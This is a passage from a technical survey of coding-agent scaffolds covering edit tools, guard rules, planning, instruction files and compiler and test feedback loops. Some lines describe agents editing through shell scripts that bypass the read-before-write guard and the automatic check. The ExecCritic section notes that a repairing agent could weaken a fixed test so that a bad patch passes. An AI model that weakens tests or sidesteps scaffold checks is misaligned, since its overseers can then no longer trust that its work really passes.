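When the tool refuses an edit, the model loses a step but sees the error and can read the file again, whereas an edit in the wrong place produces no error. Approximate matching does well in the table, but its rate of silent errors rose to 39.3% when an edit changed more than one place in the file. Replacing a whole function by name went wrong in 12.7% of cases even in unchanged files, because some files contain two functions with the same name. The zeros for exact replacement depend on the tool refusing quotations that match more than one place in the file. When Althoubi let the tool take the first match instead, 2.0% of the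 edits landed in the wrong place.

These edits came from a program, so the test leaves out the mistakes models make when they write edits themselves. Models do badly at writing unified diffs. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that a diff-like style significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the unchanged lines confuse the model. It also notes that replacement formats that separate old and new code with special markers fail if the code itself contains those markers. *SWE-Tester* (2026) chose replacement over function-level editing because function-level edits cannot change imports or constants.

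Diffs don't necessarily save tokens. In *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026), they used more tokens than rewriting the whole file because a diff contains both the old code and the new. Whole-file rewriting and replacement performed about equally in that study. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), however, diffs were more accurate than replacement. When edits were generated from known answers, diffs always reproduced the right file, while replacement failed 11 times, each time because the quoted text occurred more than once. A tool can avoid most of this harm by returning an error that requests a longer quotation.

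When quoted text doesn't exactly match the file, some edit tools try looser matches. The tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has nine stages, starting with an exact match and then ignoring trailing spaces, indentation and escape characters. One stage accepts a block whose first and last lines match even if the middle is only 30% similar. Given Althoubi's results, such a loose rule looks risky, especially for edits in several places.

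Strong models often bypass the edit tool. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its recognised edits through short Python scripts in a general-purpose scaffold. Python's built-in text replacement does nothing if the old text is missing and changes every copy if there are several, without reporting either. A scaffold that leaves editing to the shell should therefore show the model the resulting changes, for instance with `git diff`.

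### Guards around the loop

A scaffold can catch some mistakes with fixed rules that need no extra model call. Fan and colleagues' scaffold has a typical set.

| Guard | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read before write | Refuse to edit a file that the model has not read in full, or that has changed since | Edits based on a guess or an old copy |
| Check after each edit | Run a quick code checker on an edited Python file and add its findings to the result | Syntax errors and undefined names that would otherwise surface later, in the tests |
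| Truncation | Cut each tool result at 24,000 characters | One long log filling the context window |
| Repeated-call detection | Remind the model after five identical calls in a row, and end the run after eight that fail | Spending the whole budget on the same error |
| Step limit | Stop after 300 steps | Runs that never finish |

The scaffold also rejects file paths outside the project and commands such as `sudo` or `git push`. Fan and colleagues kept all these guards on in every setting, so their study shows what the typed tools add to the pass rate as a package, but not how much each guard adds. Edits made through the shell bypass both the reading rule and the automatic check.

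Each rule also has gaps. The rule against repeated calls checks only for identical calls in a row, so it misses two failing commands that alternate. Truncation can remove an important line, which is why mini-SWE-agent keeps the beginning and end of a long output. Truncation is uncommon, however. When Liu and Han measured tool results in three scaffolds with GLM-5.3-Flash, nine out of ten were no longer than about 3,100 characters.

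The ten-step limit in the Django experiment described earlier stopped many runs too soon. A limit of 300 steps rarely matters, and in Liu and Han's first runs it caused at most two failures in any set of 45 or 447 tasks. More tasks failed because of the maximum length of a single reply, a limit that the basic loop doesn't include. A reply that hits this limit while the model is still reasoning contains no tool call, and a simple loop treats that as the end of the work. With Qwen3.8-27B on 447 tasks, 34 OpenCode runs ended on a cut-off reply, and all but one of them failed. Claude Code had cut-off replies in 52 runs, but it asked the model to continue, and only one run failed this way. Adding this request may not be enough to solve the problem, though. When Liu and Han added it to OpenCode and reran 41 of the failed tasks, the average pass rate was 63.4%, compared with 58.5% when the unmodified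 version reran them. That difference is within the range of chance.

A scaffold can also check a shell command before it runs. Althoubi tried this on 9,930 valid and invalid commands. Checking the syntax and whether the program exists caught half the invalid commands and never blocked a valid one. Also checking the options against each program's help text raised this to 95.8% but flagged 10% of valid commands, so he recommends that the options check only issue a warning. Checking commands helps less than checking edits, because most invalid commands produce an error message anyway.

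### Models trained in one scaffold and used in another

The 30B model's requests for missing tools are part of a wider problem. Developers of open models often train them on recorded runs from a single scaffold, usually OpenHands, so the models learn that scaffold's conventions along with how to program. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran such models and the base models they were built from on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds.

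| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, base | 29.0% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, trained in OpenHands | 52.6% | 37.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | 25.2% | 14.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, trained in OpenHands | 49.7% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 35.8% |

Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode because OpenCode could not read the format of the model's tool calls, so most of its runs contained no usable action.

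Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the losses to the training because the base models vary less. The base models do vary less in points, but the base Qwen3-32B still lost 21 points, almost three-quarters of its score, when it was moved to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego, which started from that model, kept 71% of its score there. Part of the loss in mini-SWE-agent therefore seems to occur because models of this size struggle with a bare shell, as the 30B Nemotron did. The trained models also beat their base models in every scaffold except where the tool-call format failed. Three of the four OpenHands scores in the table come from earlier publications, which makes the comparison somewhat less certain.

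Training on a mixture of formats does not guarantee that a model will perform well in every scaffold. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 had such training and scored 50.5% in OpenHands and 50.8% in Claude Code, but only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues then trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code runs that included a planning phase. Without a separate plan at test time, its score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, but only from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode and from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-SWE-agent.

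Larger developers now test whether a model's abilities carry over between scaffolds. DeepSeek ran its *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) in eight configurations from six families of scaffolds and reports that its abilities carry over well. Liu and Han's independent runs on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks support this, with three scaffolds scoring within about three points of each other, although OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. With a smaller open model, a few trial runs in the intended scaffold will show whether the scaffold can read the model's tool calls. Unreadable tool calls are the easiest of these failures to find and the most damaging to miss.

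## Planning before and during the work

A plan lists the changes a task needs and the order in which to make them. The basic loop doesn't require one, because the model only has to choose its next action. A scaffold can add planning through the model's own reasoning, a document written before the first edit, a task list that the model updates as it works, program code that sets the order of the stages, or a second model that plans for the first.

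### Forms of planning

Most loops include some planning, because the model reasons briefly before its tool calls. The standing instructions often suggest an order too. SWE-agent's instructions tell the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch, but nothing enforces that order. The instructions and the reasoning stay in the record, but the model has to attend to them alongside a growing amount of file contents and error messages.

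Some scaffolds have the model write a plan before any edit. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a scaffold in which the main agent starts a separate planner that has no tools for writing files. The planner saves its plan to a file, and the user approves it or sends it back with comments. An earlier version instead switched the whole agent into a read-only mode, but the agent sometimes failed to leave that mode and a person had to step in. Keeping the plan in a file also lets the agent read it again after compaction.

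Fan and colleagues have the model create a task list with a tool named `update_plan`. The model sends the complete list again whenever something changes and marks exactly one item as in progress. The scaffold keeps the list outside the record and adds the latest version to the input of every call, so the model always has the current plan and old versions don't accumulate.

In Agentless, a program decides the order of work. The model first picks likely files from the repository's structure, narrows these to specific functions and lines, and writes several patches there. The program then runs tests and selects one patch. Each stage receives only what the previous one passed on, which keeps the prompts short. But if the first stage picks the wrong file, the later stages cannot look elsewhere. In the long-prompt experiment described earlier, Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better in Agentless than in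 the CodeAct loop, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well in both.

The work can also be split between a planning model and an editing model. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lets a cheap model investigate the bug until it first tries to edit a source file. The scaffold blocks that edit and sends the issue and the record so far to a stronger model, which has no tools and returns one plan. The cheap model receives the plan as a message and continues with its files and record intact. A later section covers plans that divide work among several agents.

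### Turning the task list on and off

Fan and colleagues ran their scaffold with and without the task list, keeping the loop, the tools and the handling of long records the same. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Pass rate, without → with list | Cost per task | Runs that ended without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 68.6% → 27.8% |
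| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 15.6% → 24.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 1.4% → 2.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 2.0% → 1.2% |

Only the 30B model's gain is statistically significant. Without the list, its median run lasted five steps, and most runs ended while the model was still looking for the right code. With the list, the median was 40 steps. A reply without a tool call ends the run, and the scaffold's first reminder is an instruction to call `update_plan` before doing anything else. Later reminders show the unfinished items. These reminders probably kept the small model going long enough to attempt a fix.

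Even without the list, the two strongest models made an edit in nearly every run. The list shortened the median run from 108 to 74 steps for the 550B model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly by removing repeated checks after the edit. For the 550B model, the cost per solved task fell from about $4.88 to $3.54, but it solved ten fewer of the 500 tasks. With only one run per setting, that drop could be chance, or a few of the skipped checks may have mattered.

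The 120B model did worse on both measures, and more of its runs ended without an edit. But on Terminal-Bench its pass rate stayed at 28.1% and its cost fell from $0.38 to $0.28, so a designer can't predict the effect from model size alone. The experiment tested only one kind of list with one set of prompts.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested the effect of the plan in SWE-agent's instructions, using 21,120 trajectories from GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models, though only slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which followed much of the same order without it. Repeating the plan every five steps improved all four, which suggests that a plan helps partly by staying visible.

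Models did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the researchers removed only the phase for reproducing the bug, success rates fell notably, even for models that often skipped that phase anyway. Part of this result has little to do with planning, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls in 349 of its runs under the shortened plan, and many of those runs ended early. Adding a sensible phase could also hurt. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks when the plan began with running the existing tests, perhaps because the long test output distracted it from the bug.

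### Plans from a stronger model

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, varying only the source of the plan to measure its effect.

| Source of the plan | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The planner could explore the repository for up to 500 turns before the 30B model started its own 100. The planner could not change any code, but it could find the faulty file and work out the fix. The 15-point gain from Sonnet's plan therefore comes from both better planning and extra investigation by a stronger model. Sonnet's lead over Opus is 9 to 18 tasks out of 500, which may be due to chance.

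Patel and colleagues held the investigation fixed by giving their planner only what the cheap model had already found. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner, Qwen3-Coder-30B in SWE-agent rose from 50.2% to 65.0% on the same benchmark, at a planning cost of about five cents per task. Having GPT-5.6 Sol review the run repeatedly, as another system does, gave 67.6% at nearly nine times the planning cost, and the gain over a single plan could be due to chance. On a multilingual benchmark, the single plan raised the score from 28.3% to 43.0%. The fixes for both benchmarks are public, so some may have been in the planner's training data.

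Patel and colleagues also restarted 223 failed runs from the last reasoning step before the first edit. Without a plan, 4.0% of them succeeded. The success rate was 5.4% with a plan from the same 30B model, 13.9% with one from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 35.4% with one from GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate planning call to the same model thus added almost nothing here, although self-planning raised the score by 5.4 points in the DCAS experiment, perhaps because the DCAS planner could look for new information. A poor plan can also make a successful run fail. Of 178 runs that had originally succeeded, 10 failed when restarted without a plan, 10 with GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, and 26 with plans from the weaker Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

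The timing of the plan seems to matter less than the planner. The cheap model made its first source edit about 60% of the way through a typical run. Across the same 161 failed runs, a plan given at the last reasoning step before that edit recovered 34.8%. A plan given immediately before the edit recovered 31.1%, as did one given 90% of the way through the run. A plan given 20% of the way through recovered 26.7%. These differences could be due to chance.

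*CodeScout* (Suri, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves the task description before the run starts. It prompts a model to name up to 15 relevant places in the repository, analyses each one, and rewrites the issue with steps to reproduce the problem, places to look and possible fixes. In SWE-agent, this raised the number of solved tasks from 194 to 209 for GPT-5 mini and from 183 to 207 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Asking the agents to do the same analysis during the run instead lowered the numbers to 177 and 158. The runs had cost limits of a dollar or less, so the analysis may have used up money that the agents needed for the fix.

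### Training the model to plan

A separate planning phase requires extra calls, so Thangarajah and colleagues tried to build its benefits into the model. They trained two versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B on the 576 successful Claude Code runs mentioned earlier, one on only the planning phases and the other on the complete runs.

| Training | No planning phase at test time | Own plan first |
|---|---|---|
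| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning phases only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Complete runs | 52.8% | 55.8% |

Both trained versions beat the untrained model even when only the untrained model had a planning phase. Only the version that had seen plans carried out gained from writing its own plan first. It came within two points of the untrained model working from Sonnet's plans, and scored slightly higher, 57.2%, in a newer release of Claude Code.

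Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the model learned habits such as when to stop exploring and how to divide up the work. But they did not train a comparison version on successful runs without a planning phase, so some of the gain may come just from training on successful runs in Claude Code. The much smaller gains in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent fit that explanation too.

### Plan modes and specifications

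Plans also let people correct a misunderstanding before the agent writes code. According to *Waypoint* (2026), specification-first tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro produce a specification, then a technical plan, then a task list, and a person reviews each before the tool generates the next. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, but it found no earlier broad study of the practice. The effect of specification-first development on pass rates is still unclear.

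Planning may benefit users without improving the code. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), people used a spreadsheet agent with and without a plan mode. They preferred the plan mode, where 37% of their requirements came from the agent's questions. The total number of requirements and the final spreadsheets were similar in both modes. Spreadsheet work is not programming, but the result is a reason not to treat user approval of a plan as evidence of better output.

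A specification helps most when a program can check the code against it. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent reads the specification, writes the type definitions and database schemas, creates unit tests, and only then writes the main logic. With Claude Opus, the code usually matched the specification after a few rounds. A GLM model broke the specified types and interfaces more often, which caused type errors and failures that developers had to fix.

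### Instruction files such as AGENTS.md

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* compared agent-generated instruction files with developer-written ones. Generated files raised the cost by 20% on 300 tasks from popular repositories and by 23% on 138 tasks from lesser-known ones, without improving the success rate. Developer-written files did significantly better than generated ones, but their 2.4% improvement over having no file could be due to chance.

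The agents did follow the instructions. They explored and tested more, which raised the cost. Repository overviews did not help, so the researchers recommend leaving out generated files and limiting the rest to requirements the agent cannot find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

Khatri's study also found no effect on correctness, but it had only 15 to 17 tasks per agent. According to his simulation, 17 tasks would reveal even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and reliably finding a 10-point effect would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that an average near zero can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others.

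One specific warning did seem to save time. The file for the compiler project opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and needed about 34 minutes instead of 45. This comparison covers only five tasks, so the saving is tentative.

### How plans fail

Some plans lock in a wrong assumption early. Liu and colleagues found this in runs where the standard plan required a test that reproduces the bug. The model wrote an incorrect test, then tried patch after patch to make it pass. In the trajectory, the model repeatedly edits the same source file while the unchanged test keeps failing. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although it may have remembered the fix from training. A useful rule is to have the model reread the issue and check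 the test after two or three such failures.

Other plans go out of date. The plan in PAUSE, for instance, is provided once and stays the same when later test results contradict it. One sign of an outdated plan is a trajectory in which the model gets an unexpected result and still takes the next planned action. In a scaffold with a task list, another sign is a long stretch without an `update_plan` call, especially if the model is editing files that the list doesn't mention. Reminders keep the plan visible but don't correct it, so the scaffold should ask for a revised plan when a check fails.

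Steps can also be too coarse to check. An item such as "implement the feature" stays in progress for most of the run, and the first test comes after many edits, when it is hard to tell which edit caused a failure. In an extreme case, one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent read code for three steps, edited a file and submitted a patch that didn't work, without checking it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that agents that read before editing and spend more effort on validation succeed more often. Premature editing is visible within the first ten steps, early enough for a scaffold to flag the run.

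Liu and colleagues measure how closely a run follows its plan with three fractions: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that first occur in the planned order, and the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or not. The overall score is the cube root of their product. If the plan has four phases and a run only reads and edits, the fractions are 2/4, 2/4 and 4/4, and the score is about 0.63. The score is more useful for finding where a run left its plan than for judging whether it succeeded. GPT-5 mini skipped the reproduction test on easy tasks, so it followed the plan more closely on tasks it failed than on those it solved, though the difference wasn't significant.

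### A feature in checkable steps

Suppose a program for tracking expenses has a command, `export`, that writes all expenses to a file. A user wants `export --month 2026-03` to write only the expenses from that month. "Read the code, add the option, test it" would be too coarse a plan. A better one ends every step with a check that gives a clear result:

| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the functions that read the options and load the expenses, and look at how the data stores dates. | The plan names both functions and every date format in the data. A copy of the current `export` output exists for comparison. |
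| 2. Write tests for a month with expenses, a month without any, the invalid month `2026-13`, and `export` without the option. | The first three tests fail because the option doesn't exist yet. The last one passes. |
| 3. Write a function that decides whether a date falls in a given month. | It gives the right answer for 1 March, 31 March and 1 April in every date format from step 1, and rejects `2026-13`. |
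| 4. Add the option and connect it to the function. | All four tests from step 2 pass. |
| 5. Run the project's full test suite. | All tests pass, and `export` without the option produces the same output as before. |

Step 1 tests the assumption most likely to cause trouble. If older entries store dates as `14/03/2026`, the model can change step 3 before it writes code that depends on a single format. If step 3 passes and step 4 fails, the fault is probably in the connection between the option and the function, so the model has little code to search.

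The test for `2026-13` has to check that the error message is about the invalid month. Before the option exists, the command already rejects `--month` as unknown, so a test that only expects an error would pass in step 2 without testing anything.

The user should read the cases in step 2 before the work continues, because the ORACLE-SWE experiments showed that agents often miss part of a requirement when they write their own tests. Here the user might notice that nobody has decided whether an empty month should produce an empty file or an error message.

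## Using compilers and tests as feedback

A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Its error message usually gives the place of the fault and the kind of fault. If the types don't match, it also gives the type it expected and the type it found. (A type is the kind of value an expression has, such as a whole number or a list.)

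A failing test gives the model less information than a compiler error. It shows that one behavior is wrong, for instance that the program returned 0 for an input whose correct answer was 2. It seldom shows why, because the mistake could be in any line that ran before the program returned. A crash falls in between, since the error output normally includes the line where the program stopped.

### How much detail a model can use

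Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, measured how much the detail in a compiler message helps. They took ten correct programs in Shplait, a small teaching language, and made 60 broken copies with one type error each. In a program for search trees, for example, they replaced `append`, which joins two lists, with `cons`, which adds one element to a list. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B then tried to repair each copy inside the scaffold Aider, ten times under each of four conditions:

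| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| No type check | Only the failed tests |
| Minimal message | The two types that clash, here `Int` and `Listof(Int)` |
| Standard message | Also the expression and line where the compiler noticed the clash |
| Full message | Also the other expressions that led the compiler to those types |

The model repaired more programs when the error messages had more detail, and type errors helped it more than failed tests alone. The standard message pointed to the faulty line in 39 of the 60 programs. In the other 21, it pointed to a line up to 44 lines away, and the longer message was more likely to include the real source of the error.

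Of the programs whose type error the model fixed, 97.9% also passed all their tests. But these were textbook algorithms, each with a single planted mistake, so the figure probably doesn't hold for code that a model writes from scratch.

### The loop step by step

A scaffold can run the compiler first and the tests second, because code that doesn't compile can't be tested:

```
code = call the model with the task

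repeat up to N times:
    errors = compile code
    if there are no errors:
        errors = run the tests
    if there are still no errors:
        stop and hand over code
    feedback = errors, shortened
    code = call the model with the task, code and feedback
```

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, gave 16 models 699 small tasks in C. They sent each model its program and the compiler's output and asked it to fix the code, for up to five rounds and without any tests. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. On the tasks where the loop did better than a single call, syntax errors fell by 75% and references to undefined names by 87%. Kjellberg and colleagues measured how closely the programs resembled a reference solution, but did not test whether they gave the right output.

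The shortening step matters because one mistake can cause many errors. If the model misspells a type name, the compiler may report an error everywhere the name occurs. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, found that compiler reports on finished Rust files contained 13.8 different errors on average, and sometimes several hundred.

Given the Shplait results, it is better to send fewer errors than to strip the detail from each one. A sensible rule is to keep the first few compiler errors in full, since earlier errors often cause later ones, and to state how many the scaffold left out. Test programs usually print their summary at the end, so for test output the scaffold can keep the summary and the full output of one or two failures. If it saves the complete log to a file, the model can search the rest.

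Some scaffolds let the model decide when to compile. *Trellis* (2026) found that, with three open-weight models, 24% to 37% of the attempts that produced a patch introduced a compiler error at some point. Among the attempts that ended with compiler errors, 17% to 38% had an error in a file that the model never compiled again. An automatic check after each edit, like the guard described earlier, would report these errors immediately. The repairs are often small, and 40% to 60% of the successful ones needed changes only inside the original edit.

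### Learning Idris from compiler errors

Feedback from a compiler should help most with a language the model barely knows. Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, tested this on Idris, a rare language with a very strict type system. They gave GPT-5 56 exercises from Exercism, a website for practicing programming. In a single call, GPT-5 solved 45 of 50 matching exercises in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang, but only 22 of the 56 in Idris. They then tried several kinds of help on the exercises it had failed:

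| Help given to GPT-5 | Solved, of 56 |
|---|---|
| None, one call | 22 |
| Failed tests reported by the website, one round | 27 |
| Failed tests reported by the website, five rounds | 27 |
| A guide to common Idris errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Local compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

One exercise, Bob, requires a function that answers a remark the way a bored teenager would. It has to return "Sure." to a question, "Whoa, chill out!" to shouting, "Fine. Be that way!" to silence and "Whatever." to most other things. GPT-5's first version had a reasonable plan but did not compile because it had syntax errors, missing imports and calls to helper functions that did not exist.

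Over five rounds, GPT-5 used the compiler's messages to correct errors in its Idris program. It replaced a list of cases ending in `| otherwise = "Whatever."` with a chain of `if` and `else`, removed imports that Idris did not support, and wrote its own functions for checking characters. The final program compiled and passed all the tests.

Bob's faults were typical of the first round of answers, in which the most common compiler errors were undefined names (123 cases) and ambiguous names, where the compiler could not tell which definition the code meant (111 cases). Only 11 errors were type mismatches. A compiler message identifies the exact name that is wrong, whereas a manual can only give general rules. On the hard exercises, GPT-5 spent most of its rounds fixing compiler errors and needed few more to pass the tests. On the two exercises it never solved, its fixes kept causing new compiler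 errors elsewhere.

The study leaves some doubt about the size of the gain. The loop could run the exercise's own tests, so 54 is not a score on hidden tests. It also had up to 20 rounds while the runs with manuals had one call, and Li and Krishnamachari did not test what 20 fresh attempts would achieve. The paper's table of gains is also off by one, since it lists 31 more solved exercises for the loop than for the baseline, but 54 minus 22 is 32. The printed gains would all be right for a baseline of 23, which would also fit the 33 unsolved exercises in the text. These problems are far too small to explain a rise from 22 to 54, but a model that knows the language well has less to gain.

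### Which errors the loop fixes

*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) measured the effect in five better-known languages. Six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, attempted 1,651 programming-contest problems with and without two rounds of feedback. The table gives the average change in percentage points. The first column is for pass@1, and the others are for how often a test run ended in each kind of failure.

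| Language | Problems solved | Did not compile | Wrong output | Too slow | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | +6 | −8 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| C++ | +5 | −5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| C | +5 | −4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Java | +4 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Python | +4 | 0 | +1 | −3 | −2 |

Rust gained most because its compiler is strict and the models made many errors that it could catch. But some of the Rust programs that now compiled gave wrong answers, so wrong output became more common. Feedback didn't reduce wrong output in any language. Part of the reason may be that the models received the full message after a compiler error, but after a wrong answer they were told only that the program had failed the tests, without the input or the expected output.

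In *AdaTrans*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the errors in each round as GPT-4o mini translated 104 C programs into Rust. Unlike C, Rust has ownership rules that control which part of a program may use or change a piece of memory. In each of up to 20 rounds, the system compiled the program and ran two or three example tests. Twenty-five programs worked immediately. In the first repair round, 42.3% of the remaining programs compiled but behaved wrongly, 38.5% broke the ownership rules, and 19.2% had syntax or type errors. By round 19, the share with wrong behavior was 85.7%, but only about seven programs were left. The number with wrong behavior had fallen, and their share rose because the loop had fixed most of the other errors. A later section covers how repair rates differ by error type on HumanEval.

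AdaTrans looks up repair advice for the compiler's error code and adjusts the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, to suit the type of error. It uses a low temperature for syntax errors. For wrong behavior it uses a high one, so that the model tries a different approach instead of making another small edit. When the same type of error occurs a fourth time in a row, the scaffold discards the draft and translates the C program again. Liu and colleagues chose this limit from their logs. After the first error of a type, the loop solved the problem within five more rounds 51.0% of the time. After the fourth in a row, that fell to 9.1%, though from only 11 cases.

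The full system solved 81.1% of the problems. A plain loop that stopped as soon as the code compiled solved 46.8%, although 96.8% of its programs compiled. The plain loop also lacked the advice and the temperature changes, so the 34-point gap doesn't measure the value of tests alone. Twenty separate translations without any feedback reached 61.5%, but this is a pass@20 score, which assumes that someone can pick out the correct one. Even with tests in the loop, nine programs in one run passed the examples and then failed the full test suite.

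### Feedback while the code is still being written

Compilers normally check finished files, so a model can write a hundred lines that depend on an early mistake. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built a tool that checks Rust code while the model is still writing it.

One of their examples is a function that removes the header from a message. The model stores a reference to the header in `tag`, deletes the header from the message, and then uses `tag`. Rust forbids this because `tag` points into text that has since changed. The error is unavoidable as soon as the model writes `tag.` on the fourth line, but an ordinary compiler needs the whole function to find it.

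The tool copies the unfinished code, closes the open brackets in the copy and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. It then runs the normal Rust compiler on the copy. The placeholders are designed not to cause errors of their own, so an error should mean that no continuation can make the code valid. When there is an error, the scaffold stops the model and sends it the partial code with the error message. In the example, the model fixes the function by storing a separate copy of the header.

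They tested seven models on translating C libraries into Rust and on writing small programs with recently changed libraries. With either kind of feedback, the model had the same maximum number of rounds. These are the averages across the models:

| | No feedback | Feedback on finished code | Feedback while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: did not compile | 62.2% | 18.6% | 12.7% |
| Translation: passed the tests | 24.5% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
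| Changed libraries: did not compile | 69.5% | 22.9% | 13.6% |
| Changed libraries: passed the tests | 28.3% | 69.3% | 73.6% |

Ordinary feedback more than doubled the share of correct programs, which accounted for most of the gain. Earlier feedback added only a few points on average, although it helped some models a lot. With it, Kimi K2.7 rose from 39.9% to 53.9% on translation, but the small Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 48.3% to 41.7% on the changed libraries.

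The savings in time are clearer. The tool typically reported an error three lines after the faulty code, while the ordinary compiler reported it 89 lines later. Feedback from the tool added 135 seconds to the average running time, while feedback on finished files added 233. The tool's reports were also shorter, with 5.5 different errors on average instead of 13.8. But the tool required about 5,000 lines of code for Rust alone, and a scaffold can use it only if the scaffold receives the model's output as the model produces it.

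### Tests that the model writes itself

A compiler cannot detect that a program does the wrong thing, and in a bug-fixing task the project's existing tests often miss the reported problem, so the model has to write its own test. In one Django task, the code was supposed to check the type of an argument named `real_apps`. The first patch did so only if the argument was not empty, so it accepted an empty list unchecked. The model wrote a test that supplied an empty list and required an error. The test failed, and the model changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, so that empty lists were checked too.

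If the model overlooks the empty list when it writes the patch, it may overlook it again when it writes the test. The test then passes, and the loop stops with the bug still there. A wrong test can also make the loop reject a correct patch, and the model may then keep changing its code to satisfy the test, as in the planning experiments described earlier. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that wrong expectations in a test can redirect the repair.

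Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, from which the Django example comes, measured both the benefit and the harm on SWE-bench Verified. One agent wrote a test from the issue and the old code, without seeing any patch. The scaffold accepted the test only if it failed on the old code, because a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. It then kept the test fixed while a second agent, running Qwen3.5-35B, revised its patch up to five times. If the first agent produced no acceptable test, the original patch went to grading. The second agent was the same in every row, and only the source of the tests changed:

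| Source of the tests | Tests that failed on the old code and passed on the real fix | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% |

Tests written by the untrained Qwen model led to worse results than using no tests. Few of them matched the real fix, so the loop often pushed the repairing agent toward the wrong goal. After training, the same model's tests worked nearly as well as those from the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. When Tao and colleagues also trained the repairing agent, the pair solved 72.6%, compared with 68.3% for that agent without tests. Using tests took more computation, and the researchers did not compare this with using the same amount of computation for extra attempts.

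Checking that a test fails on the old code catches only some bad tests, since a test with a wrong expectation fails there too. Keeping the test fixed prevents the repairing agent from weakening it to make a bad patch pass, but the agent then needs a way to proceed when the test is wrong. ExecCritic lets it submit a patch that fails the test if it concludes that the test is incomplete or mistaken.

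Strong models also benefit, but less on tasks with many requirements. With its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. With the benchmark's tests it reached 73.4% on Pro, so better feedback could have helped. In a typical Pro task, the fix must make three failing tests pass, compared with one in Verified. ExecCritic writes tests for only one behavior per issue, which Tao and colleagues suggest leaves other requirements unchecked. If so, a scaffold for larger tasks should have the model list the requirements first and write a test for each.

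## Using debuggers and sanitizers

A debugger can help show why a test fails. It pauses a running program at a line the user chooses, called a breakpoint, and displays the values of the program's variables and the chain of function calls that led to that line. The user can then run the program one line at a time and watch the values change. A sanitizer, which is more automatic, adds checks to a program during compilation so that the running program stops at a memory error and reports where it happened.

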